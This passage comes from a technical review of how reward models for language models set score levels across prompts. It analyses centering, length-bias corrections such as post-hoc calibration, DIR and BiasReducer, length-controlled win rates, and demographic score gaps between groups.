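Finally, they asked two of Anthropic's language models to rate each response ten times and averaged the ratings. Selecting by these averages gave 3.23 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 3.26 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Centering lowered these results by 0.10 and 0.22, respectively.

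### Summaries and checkable instructions

Helpfulness ratings are subjective, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the test with two other measures of quality. RoSE contains summaries of news articles, each scored by how many short factual statements from a list it covers. They used 500 articles with eight summaries each. Centering lowered average coverage for five of the six reward models, by up to 5.2 percentage points, although the interval for Tulu-3 included zero. For the sixth, ArmoRM, coverage rose by a negligible 0.3 points.

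IFEval prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The test used 541 prompts with six responses each. Centering lowered the share of selected responses that followed all their instructions by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points, and the loss was clear for all six models.

The IFEval data show how a gap between prompts can reflect quality. All six responses passed for 218 prompts, and all six failed for 54. For these prompts, which make up half of the total, the pass rate depends heavily on how many responses a developer keeps from each prompt and not at all on which ones. Centering treats the best of six failures the same as the best of six successes.

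These tests center the scores for each prompt separately. A developer who wanted to equalize coding and safety scores could instead subtract one number per category, which would remove less information because it would keep the differences between prompts in the same category. HelpSteer covers tasks such as summarizing, rewriting and answering questions, all rated for helpfulness, so its results don't show whether the 2.9-point gap between the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF reflects quality.

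It is also unclear whether better selections produce better language models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data by raw scores and by centered scores, then trained a small language model on each selection using DPO. The selections were quite different, but both trained models won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the model they started from, and neither beat the other, so the experiment doesn't show which selection is better. The two judge models were also unreliable. When the answers swapped places, one gave the same verdict on only about a quarter of the prompts and the other on about a tenth.

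### Teaching a reward model the right levels

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models on human ratings, in three versions that differed only in what they learned about score levels:

- The correct version pulls each prompt's average score toward the average rating of its responses.
- The permuted version shuffles these averages, so that each prompt gets the average of another prompt.
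- The omitted version trains only on differences within prompts.

All three were trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. The table shows results on 1,123 new prompts, averaged over five training runs. Random selection from this pool gives an average rating of 2.85.

| Parameters | Target for averages | Rating of selected responses | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
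| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 3.20 | 74.2% |

The correct version selected higher-rated responses than both others in every matched set of runs, although the omitted version was best at ranking responses within prompts at both sizes. A developer who picked a reward model by its accuracy on a standard benchmark would therefore choose the wrong one for filtering a dataset.

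They repeated the comparison with training data from NVIDIA's successor dataset, which has two responses per prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had argued in *HelpSteer2* that scores can be compared across prompts if a model learns from ratings, but not if it learns from pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss. At 1.7 billion parameters, models trained on the ratings with correct averages selected HelpSteer responses with an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for Bradley-Terry models. This supports the recommendation to train on ratings, but the contrast is weaker than the argument implies, because the score levels of existing models trained on pairs were also informative.

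Even the omitted version learned useful levels. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained it on the HelpSteer2 data and centered its scores, the average rating of its selection fell from 3.18 to 3.02. Nothing in its training pushed the levels toward the right values, so it must have learned them through learning what makes one answer better than another. For the permuted version, which had learned wrong levels, centering lowered the average rating by only 0.07 points.

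A language model's scores can also match reference labels better across a whole dataset than among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a model that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across the dataset, but only 0.27 within prompts. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help with choosing among answers to one prompt. Using the model to pick the best of four answers achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

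### Levels learned from user satisfaction

Another way to get comparable levels is to learn from users' reactions. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, collected 186,000 responses from real conversations with chatbots. A language model read each user's next message and sorted the reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model learns the probability that a reaction $y$ is above each level, and its score is the expected level:

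$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x).$$

Here $x$ includes both the conversation and the response. To test whether scores were comparable across requests, Peng and colleagues used 948 responses from other conversations. They labeled each one positive or negative from the user's reaction, using the same procedure as before but with two levels instead of four. They then paired positive responses with negative ones from any conversation and measured how often the positive one scored higher. WildReward did much better than several reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

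This advantage may be partly due to the test, because the labels came from the same kind of users and the same labeling procedure as WildReward's training data. On HelpSteer, where annotators supplied the ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that WildReward's selection had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six ordinary reward models. Centering WildReward's scores lowered that average by 0.17, so its score levels were informative, but no more so than those of the ordinary models.

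User satisfaction can also introduce a bias against a whole category. Users often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that reflected such complaints. With this correction, the smaller version of WildReward scored the refusal higher on 90.4 percent of test prompts where refusing was right, compared with 28.5 percent without it.

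### Scores cluster by prompt more than ratings do

The between-prompt variance share measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between prompts. Write the score of response $j$ to prompt $p$ as $s_{pj} = m + a_p + e_{pj}$, where $m$ is the overall average, $a_p$ is the same for all responses to the prompt, and $e_{pj}$ varies among them. The share is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(a_p)}{\operatorname{Var}(a_p) + \operatorname{Var}(e_{pj})}.$$

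It is 1 if all responses to a prompt get the same score, and 0 if scores for the same prompt are no more alike than scores for different prompts. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance.

| Source of the scores | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Six reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

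The human ratings differ between the datasets partly because of how NVIDIA collected them. In HelpSteer, one language model wrote all four responses, so a prompt that was hard for it could produce four poor answers, and annotators rated each response independently. In HelpSteer2, the two responses always came from different sources, such as a weak model and a strong one. Wang and colleagues also had the same annotators rate both responses, one after the other, so that the ratings would reflect how much better one response was. Both changes make ratings differ more within prompts. The prompts and annotators changed too, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't separate the effects of all these changes.

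The HelpSteer2 annotators rated responses one after the other, but this didn't remove every difference between prompts. The between-prompt share is near zero for their helpfulness ratings but about 0.63 for their complexity ratings, almost as high as in HelpSteer.

Noise in the human ratings explains some of the gap between people and reward models, because disagreement among annotators adds variation within prompts. In HelpSteer, correcting for this noise raises the share of variation in human ratings that lies between prompts to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the annotators were. That range overlaps with the range for the reward models. In HelpSteer2, the corrected share is still about zero, so noise can't explain the clustering there.

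Some of the clustering in HelpSteer clearly reflects quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared each reward model's average score for two of a prompt's responses with the average human rating of the other two. Across prompts, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the first two responses correlated at 0.38 with those of the other two, so the reward models came fairly close to predicting those ratings as well as human ratings did.

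But scores also cluster for reasons unrelated to quality. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the scores still clustered by original prompt, but their correlation with human ratings of each prompt's responses dropped from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Answers to the same prompt probably share features, such as topic and format, that affect the score whether or not the answers do what the user asked.

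Comparing long and short prompts is closer to comparing task categories. In HelpSteer2, all 17 scorers gave lower average scores to responses to longer single-turn prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The human ratings differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could be chance, and 10 of the 17 scorers had a clearly larger gap. This looks like a bias against long prompts, although the rating procedure may have hidden a real difference in quality.

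Score levels can therefore contain both useful information and error, and centering removes both. The between-prompt share doesn't show which is larger. In HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly cluster by prompt, but some prompts will still have two good answers and others two bad ones, and centering removes that difference too. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centered each response's score on that of the other response to its prompt, the average human rating of the selected responses barely changed for the two Skywork models and fell by 0.13 to 0.24 points for the other four. Centering did reduce the share of selected responses that annotators had rated below the other answer, from 21–27 percent to 10–18 percent, so it may suit a developer who mainly wants to avoid the worse answer to each prompt.

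### Predicting the average score from the prompt

If score levels were arbitrary, it might be impossible to predict them for new prompts. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested this with three reward models trained on pairs. For a language model $\pi$, they tried to predict the average score of its responses,

$$\mathrm{ER}_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

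from the prompt alone. They took 1,000 prompts each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat, and averaged the scores of 32 responses to each prompt from each of five language models. They then fitted a linear formula to half of the prompts, using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.

On the other half, the predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variation in average scores for one reward model and 22 to 45 percent for the other two. They also worked within most categories, so they captured more than the differences between categories. The exceptions were mainly in mathematics and instruction following, where some predictions were less accurate than simply using the category's average.

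Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they describe as speculation. Training data with many prompts and few responses to each may lead a reward model to score all prompts on a single scale, because this helps it generalize. Or the model may learn to give refusals low scores on every prompt.

The predictions show that score levels follow a pattern, but checking whether the pattern is right requires quality labels. A reward model that took three points off every mathematics answer, for example, would have very predictable levels that were wrong.

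Hasanaliyev and colleagues used the predictions for routing, which means choosing which language model should answer a prompt. Their router sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a penalty for the model's cost. At a given cost, it generally did better than always using one model, and about as well as a method that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for it. The router compares models on the same prompt, so a prompt offset raises all their predicted scores equally and doesn't affect the choice. Routing would therefore work just as well if the score levels across prompts were wrong, so its success shows only that the predictions capture differences between language models.

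## Is a longer answer rewarded for its length or its content?

A longer answer may repeat itself, or it may cover something the shorter one leaves out, and a reward model should prefer it only in the second case. A bonus for length changes which answer to a prompt scores highest, so developers have good reason to correct it. To do that properly, they need to know how much of the reward for long answers is deserved.

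Ordinary preference data don't show whether longer answers are rewarded for their length or their content. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answers in 14 common preference datasets were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had GPT-4 answer the same questions concisely, normally and in detail, and scored the answers with ten reward models. The average scores were 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for normal ones and 4.09 for detailed ones, and all ten models ranked the three styles in that order. We would expect these results if people and reward models overrate length, but also if detailed answers are better.

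### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward $r^*$ and a bias $b$ that depends only on the length $\ell$ of the response:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell).$$

One way to correct for length is to estimate the average score at each length and subtract it. The simpler version averages the scores of all responses of similar length. The more robust version fits a line to the scores around each length, giving the most weight to the responses closest to that length. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on a single processor.

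To see what the subtraction removes, write $q(\ell)$ for the average true reward of responses of length $\ell$. The average score at that length is $q(\ell) + b(\ell)$, so the corrected score is

$$r(x,y) - \big[q(\ell) + b(\ell)\big] = r^*(x,y) - q(\ell).$$

The bias is gone, but so is the average true quality of responses of that length. For two responses to the same prompt, the corrected margin is

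$$\big[r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big] - \big[q(\ell_1) - q(\ell_2)\big].$$

This equals the true margin for every pair only if $q$ is the same at every length. Huang and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. They take the expected true margin between two responses to be zero whatever their lengths, which means assuming that long answers are on average no better than short ones.

Suppose instead that short answers have an average true quality of 2 and long ones 3, and that the reward model adds 0.5 to long answers. The average scores are 2 and 3.5, so the correction takes 1.5 points from long answers relative to short ones, three times the actual bias. A long answer with a true quality of 3.2 should beat a short one with a true quality of 2.6 by 0.6, but after the correction it loses by 0.4.

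The bias $b$ doesn't appear in the corrected score, so the method would deduct just as much quality from the scores of a reward model with no length bias. We can't detect this mistake from the scores, because they show only the sum of $q$ and $b$.

Averaging over many prompts also mixes the effect of length with differences between prompts. Essays are longer than trivia answers, so if essay prompts also have a higher offset, the average score rises with length. The correction can then penalize the longer of two essays even though the reward model gave them the same score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism in *One Bias After Another* that a correction that removes the link between length and score across a pool of prompts may not remove it among answers to one prompt.

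### A benchmark that favors short answers

Huang and colleagues tested their correction with 33 reward models on RewardBench. The regression version alone raised the average score by 2.93 points. Applying a fixed penalty per character before the regression increased the gain to 3.11 points. Five models lost accuracy with the regression alone and four with the combination, by about one point at most. The simpler averaging version was riskier. It helped most of the DPO-trained language models they used as reward models, but cut the score of one, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, from 71.5 to 49.9.

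RewardBench is a favorable test for a length correction because always choosing the shorter answer gets 60 percent of its pairs right, and 90 percent of its hard chat questions. Almost any method that lowers the scores of long answers therefore has a good chance of improving a model's RewardBench score.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that the independence assumption fails on RewardBench. They multiplied the correction by a constant $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, the standard correction, the correlation between length and score is about zero, which is the goal if length and quality are unrelated. But accuracy peaked at $\gamma = 1.4$, where the correction penalizes length. They expected this because the better answers in RewardBench tend to be shorter. The standard correction was therefore too weak for this benchmark, and it would be too strong for one where the better answers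 tend to be longer.

The same method works for formatting. Correcting for the number of headers, lists and bold phrases raised the average by 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone, possibly because the two features overlap.

### Padding, detail and information mass

Hu and colleagues investigated why a judge favors long answers. They split an answer's quality into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows with length. They measure information mass with conditional entropy, which increases with the amount of content in the answer that the question doesn't already determine.

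In one experiment, GPT-4 answered under different instructions and then compared those answers with its normal ones, so an answer of normal quality should win 50 percent of the time.

| Condition | Change in information | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer copied three times | None | Below 50% |
| Padded with trivia and unrelated details | Little | Well below 50% |
| Concise | Less | 16.0% |
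| Detailed | More | 65.8% |

The clearest evidence that GPT-4 didn't reward length for its own sake is that the copied answers lost despite being three times as long. Longer answers also didn't always win more often. When GPT-4 had to keep to a word range, its win rate rose from 20.7 percent for answers under 200 words to 71.2 percent for 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0 percent for 800 to 1,000.

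These results depend on the judge. Llama3-70B behaved like GPT-4, but the much smaller Llama3-8B gave copied answers a far higher win rate. A weak reward model might likewise reward repetition that a stronger one would penalize.

Developers can't tell from the split how much reward a longer answer deserves. Conditional entropy counts false and irrelevant details as information, so desirability has to account for whether the details are true and useful. The instructions may also have changed more than the amount of information. For example, an answer limited to the most crucial points might leave out a step the user needs.

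Rubrics can favor length for similar reasons. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study of reinforcement learning with rubrics in which 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward including something. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria, but no more of the criteria that reward leaving something out. Each added item may be real content, but such a rubric does little to discourage a policy from adding more.

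### Pairs where people preferred the longer answer

By 2025 some researchers were designing corrections that allow for useful length. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier methods made reward models less accurate by neglecting the "legitimate influence" of length. As Lamparth and colleagues summarize the results, two such methods weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered overall accuracy. One balanced answer lengths in the training data, and the other used separate outputs for length and quality. On prompts where length mattered and annotators favored the longer answer, both methods more than doubled the failure rate.

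In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a similar tradeoff with a more flexible correction. They trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trained the reward model to fit human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. The predicted reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then leveled off, so a fixed penalty per token would be wrong for many answers.

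The reward models were tested on pairs from HH-RLHF, where people had preferred the longer answer 58 percent of the time. The first three columns of numbers give accuracy in percent. The last column gives an estimate, calculated from the others, of how often each model chose the longer answer.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer one preferred | Shorter one preferred | Chose the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
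| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 57 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 | 69 |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 | 54 |

The correction lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as a loss of ability, because a model that looked only at length would get all of those pairs right. The last column supports their view. Both ordinary models chose the longer answer more often than people did, and the correction brought them close to the human rate. But a model that can't judge quality perfectly will use length as a clue, so we should expect it to exaggerate the human preference for longer answers somewhat even if the labels are right.

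The human rate is less clearly the right target. Zhao and colleagues say raters favor long answers disproportionately, which suggests the target should be lower. But they acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length, since people often value thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them.

If people prefer the longer answer in 58 percent of pairs, a reward model that is completely neutral about length, choosing the longer one in 50 percent, must disagree with their labels on at least 8 percent of pairs. This is the base-rate objection to demographic parity again, with long and short answers as the groups, and it fails only if the labels are wrong.

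*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* presents DIR, a method that aims to make rewards neutral to length by making it harder to tell from the reward model's internal representations which of two answers is longer. If longer answers are also more complete, this training may weaken the representation of completeness too.

DIR changed the scores only moderately. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the curve of average reward against length became flatter, and the correlation between the two fell from 0.533 to 0.468. The ordinary model's correlation is surprising because the preferred examples in its training data were shorter on average (623 tokens including the prompt, compared with 707). The paper concludes that ordinary training teaches the model a false rule that longer is better. But the model could also have learned to reward useful details,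 or given higher scores to prompts that call for long answers, and a correlation across the whole benchmark can't separate these explanations.

The policies provide better evidence. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a policy trained with DIR averaged 66.2 percent on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, compared with 62.8 for the baseline. It also wrote shorter answers on a separate chat benchmark (679 tokens instead of 754). The nine tests don't adjust scores for length, so the gain can't come from such an adjustment. But about three quarters of the gain came from TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, and accuracy on the reading test RACE fell from 66.5 to 62.0 percent.

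### Length-controlled win rates

Many studies of length corrections measure success with the length-controlled win rate from AlpacaEval2. The benchmark fits a regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form, the log-odds that the judge prefers model $m$ to the reference model on prompt $x$ are

$$a_m + g(\ell_m - \ell_{\text{ref}}) + h_m(x),$$

where $a_m$ represents the model's general quality, $g$ the effect of the difference in length, and $h_m(x)$ the effect of the prompt. AlpacaEval2 then sets $g$ to zero and recalculates the win rate.

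This makes the evaluation circular. The correction removes the part of the reward associated with length, and the metric does the same to the judge's preference. If some of what they remove reflects real quality, the metric can't detect the loss.

For example, suppose policy A writes long answers, and the judge's log-odds in its favor are 1.0, of which 0.8 comes from length. Half of the length effect reflects details that users need, and the other half is bias. Policy A's raw win rate is 73 percent. Removing only the bias would give 65 percent, but the length-controlled win rate removes the whole length effect and gives 55. Policy B, trained with a length correction, writes answers as long as the reference and has log-odds of 0.3, so its win rate is 57 percent on all three measures. The length-controlled win rate therefore ranks B above A, even though A is better.

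Huang and colleagues' policy results are open to this objection. Training Llama-3-8B with DPO on preferences labeled by a corrected reward model raised its length-controlled win rate from 41.8 to 51.4 percent and shortened its average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. They also used corrected reward models to rank 184 language models. The rankings usually agreed best with a version of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard that adjusts for length, which they cite as further validation.

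Some of their other evidence avoids the problem. The corrected rankings also agreed better with the ordinary Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which uses human votes. DPO training lowered the policies' average score on eight other benchmarks, but correcting the rewards made the drop smaller.

Hu and colleagues tested the metric by asking 25 professionals and researchers to compare answers from AlpacaEval. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4's answers under different instructions beat its normal answers.

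| Instruction | Human judges | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

They repeated this with Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B. In all nine comparisons, the raw win rate was closer to the human one, with an average difference of 3.9 points compared with 13.6 for the length-controlled rate. This shows that the length-controlled rate can be a poor estimate of what people prefer. It doesn't prove that the adjustment is wrong, because the human judges may have overrated length too. The adjustment may work better for ranking different language models, whose answers can differ in length mainly because of style, than for judging the effect of telling a model to be concise, which removes content.

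AdapAlpaca compares each answer with a reference answer in the same range of lengths. Human and GPT-4 win rates then differ by only about one point on average. The method also shows how much of a policy's improvement remains when answers are of similar length. DPO training raised the raw win rate of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, so most of the gain wasn't due to longer answers. But AdapAlpaca can't show whether an answer is the right length, because it would compare a 900-word answer to a yes-or-no question with another answer of about 900 words.

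A simple way around the circularity is to check the raw win rate as well. In Zhao and colleagues' DPO experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, switching to the corrected reward model shortened the average answer from 254 to 174 tokens. The length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6 to 62.2 percent, and the raw rate from 61.7 to 67.3 percent. If the judge favors long answers, as Zhao and colleagues believe, the raw rate was biased against the shorter answers, so its rise is good evidence of real improvement. When the two rates move in opposite directions, as they did with the length penalty in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, the conclusion depends on whether the length adjustment is right.

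### Changing length while keeping the answer correct

Fein and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by controlling quality directly. For each grade-school math problem in a set, they had a language model write a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). They measured how often a reward model scored each of the two correct versions above the incorrect solution. If length has no effect, the two rates should be equal.

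Fein and colleagues found a significant gap in all five reward models they tested, but not always in the same direction. An older model built on DeBERTa favored wordy solutions. Several newer models, including some of the best available, penalized them and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length.

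The correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length doesn't show, on its own, which way to correct the model. On the general benchmark RewardBench2, scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, had a positive correlation with length, 0.267. A developer who saw only this number would conclude that the model favors long answers and lower their scores. But the math test suggests that the model undervalues long answers when correctness is the same. The two results could both be right, since they come from different tasks.

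Their correction finds the direction in the model's internal representation that separates wordy correct solutions from short ones. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the representation of a response and $\mathbf{p}$ is that direction, with length 1, the corrected representation is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

The model computes its score from $\mathbf{h}'$. On RewardBench2, this lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067 for the DeBERTa model but raised it from 0.267 to 0.305 for Skywork-Llama-8B. One would expect this difference if the two models had opposite biases. Average accuracy across all five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

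Fein and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers. A version of the correction built from general chat prompts improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models and did better than Huang and colleagues' method, although this comparison is circular too. Math problems provide an independent check, because the answers are either right or wrong. On these problems, the correction nearly eliminated the correlation between length and score within prompts but raised accuracy only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, so the length bias had little effect on accuracy there.

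Even in mathematics, quality depends on more than correctness. A student may learn more from a longer explanation, while someone checking a bill may prefer a short one. A reward model could reasonably give the shorter of two correct solutions a higher score, as long as it doesn't score a wrong one above either. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of training responses designed to separate the quality of the content from its wordiness.

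### Full reports and one-word facts

The right length depends on the request. A full report on a city's flood defenses needs to cover the causes, the costs and the options, and a short answer will leave most of this out. A question about the capital of Australia needs only a one-word answer.

Suppose each prompt has a short and a long answer. For the report, the long answer is truly better by 3 points, and for the fact it is worse by 1. The reward model adds 1 point to every long answer, so its margins are 4 and 0. An ideal correction would subtract 1 point from each long answer. Subtracting the average score at each length gives a different result for each mix of prompts:

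| Share of report prompts | Subtracted from long answers | Corrected margin, report | Corrected margin, fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 | −3.6 |

The bias is 1 point in every row, but the correction ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. In the last row, a report whose long version is better by 2 points would have a corrected margin of −0.6, so the short version would win. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail for some prompts, such as requests for the most concise answer possible. They suggest adjusting $\gamma$, but a single value for a mixed dataset can't suit both reports and facts.

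*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) chooses different corrections for different datasets. It first learns how a reward model represents features such as length, formatting, confidence and flattery. For each feature, it prepares a change to the model's output layer that reduces the feature's influence. It makes this change as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on a general preference dataset by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each correction would change the scores, then applies one correction or combines several.

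Combined corrections raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points on a hard version of RM-Bench, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. The gains from a single correction depended on how it was chosen. Always applying the one that worked best on the general dataset gave gains of 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points on the three benchmarks, while choosing one for each dataset gave 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0.

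This selection step saves the cost of collecting labels that show which answers people preferred, but without them it can choose a harmful correction. In a dataset of report requests, an accurate reward model's scores would rise strongly with length because longer reports are better. BiasReducer would then be likely to choose the length correction where it does the most harm. The limit on lost accuracy only partly protects against this, because it applies to the general dataset, not the new one.

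The benchmarks are also unlikely to show this. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs where style and human preference conflict, which is why the original models averaged 32.8 percent, well below chance. Reducing the influence of style would almost certainly raise scores on such pairs. A fairer test would also include prompts where the longer or more detailed answer is better.

Training results are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with both the original and corrected versions of one reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers from 1 to 10. For Qwen3-4B, the correction raised average quality from 4.29 to 4.53 and shortened the average answer from 331 to 285 words. For Llama-3.2-3B, quality stayed about the same (4.02 and 4.01) while the average answer shortened from 318 to 291 words. The judge rated quality and wordiness separately, so these results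 don't depend on a length-adjusted win rate. But a few reports could still have become too short without much effect on the averages.

Bu and colleagues instead adjust the length correction for each prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, this method analyzes the prompt to set the weight of length in the reward. Bu and colleagues report less wordiness and better responses overall. Their approach can treat a request for a report and a question with a one-word answer differently, even in the same dataset, if the model reading the prompt correctly estimates how much detail the user wants.

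## Reward differences between groups of people

Unlike a person, a task category can't have a claim to equal treatment. If a reward model scores an answer lower because a woman asked the question, it treats her worse for an irrelevant reason, but a low score for cooking questions doesn't wrong anyone. Arguments for demographic parity based on past injustice or on protection from hostile decision-makers therefore don't apply to tasks.

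The people who rely on a task may still have a reasonable claim to help as good as other users get, allowing for how hard their questions are. Suppose poorer users ask most of the questions about tenants' rights, and a developer's pooled filter drops most of the answers because they score low. The assistant then learns little about the subject, and those users get worse help. Equalizing the scores wouldn't guarantee better help, because if the answers are bad, raising their scores only puts more bad answers into the training data.

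Treating groups of people equally doesn't always mean giving them the same answer. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. A language model, following a policy written with domain experts, labeled 1,737 pairs as calling for the same response, such as cooking instructions for a Black or a white user. It labeled another 379 as calling for different responses, such as lists of notable female or male filmmakers. For the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either approach was labeled acceptable. Demir and colleagues admit that people could contest these labels, but requiring identical answers for every pair would clearly be wrong for some of them.

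### Researchers in eight fields

Most tests of bias swap a word such as "he" for "she" and check whether the output changes. Song and colleagues object that real users rarely state their group and that different groups ask different questions, so they gave each group its own prompts. Each prompt gave a paper's title and requested an abstract, and eight reward models scored the paper's real abstract as the response. The study used 2,000 abstracts from each of the eight research fields.

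Average scores differed significantly between fields for every reward model, and at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields differed. With 16,000 abstracts, though, even a small difference is significant. The published F-statistics allow a better measure of size, the share of the variation in scores that lies between fields:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{7F}{7F + 15{,}992}.$$

The table shows this share for five of the models. It also shows the measure Song and colleagues use, which is the largest gap between two fields divided by the overall average score.

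| Reward model | RewardBench rank | Variation between fields | Largest gap / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 16% | 12% |
| ArmoRM | 2 | 3% | 10% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 16 | 6% | 40% |
| Tulu-v2.5-13b | 19 | 14% | 263% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 18% | 87% |

Song and colleagues conclude from the last column, which divides each gap by the average score, that the best reward models are also the fairest. But this division makes sense only if zero is a meaningful score. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67 percent of the overall average. Adding 10 to every score reduces the gap to 9 percent without changing any comparison. One model in the study has a gap of −112 percent because its average score is negative. The share of variation doesn't depend on the zero point, and by that measure Nemotron has the second-largest gap of the eight models.

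Topic could explain all of these gaps. The prompts don't identify the person asking, so an economics abstract would get the same score whether a physicist or an economist requested it. The abstracts may also differ in quality, although Song and colleagues assume they are equally good because experts wrote them. Fields have different conventions, and a mathematician's two sentences for specialists may be a worse answer to a general request than a biologist's summary of background, methods and results. A reward model might also just favor longer abstracts.

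Five of the other seven models rank the fields much as Nemotron does, with correlations above 0.8. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign of systemic bias, but the models would also agree if they all judged the abstracts correctly. Eurus nearly reverses Nemotron's order, with a correlation of −0.74, so the two rankings can't both reflect quality.

The study also has only one response per prompt, so it can't separate a harmless prompt offset from a difference that would affect a policy. To find out whether economists would get worse help, one could give the reward models a sound abstract and a flawed one from each field and compare how often they score the sound one higher.

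### The same answer with a different group cue

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added a short statement, such as "I am a woman," in front of an otherwise unchanged answer. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF and on pairs of Reddit comments, where the comment with more upvotes counts as preferred.

One of the models was trained on data from a legal advice forum. Given two copies of an answer, it scored the copy with "I am a woman" higher than the one with "I am a man" about 90 percent of the time. It scored "I am black" higher than "I am white" 79 percent of the time. These rates measure how often one copy scored higher, but not by how much, since a lead of a thousandth of a point counts the same as a lead of three points.

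A second test shows the size of the effect more clearly. Kumar and colleagues attached different statements to the better and the worse answer and measured how often the model still chose the better one. Without statements, it did so 79 percent of the time.

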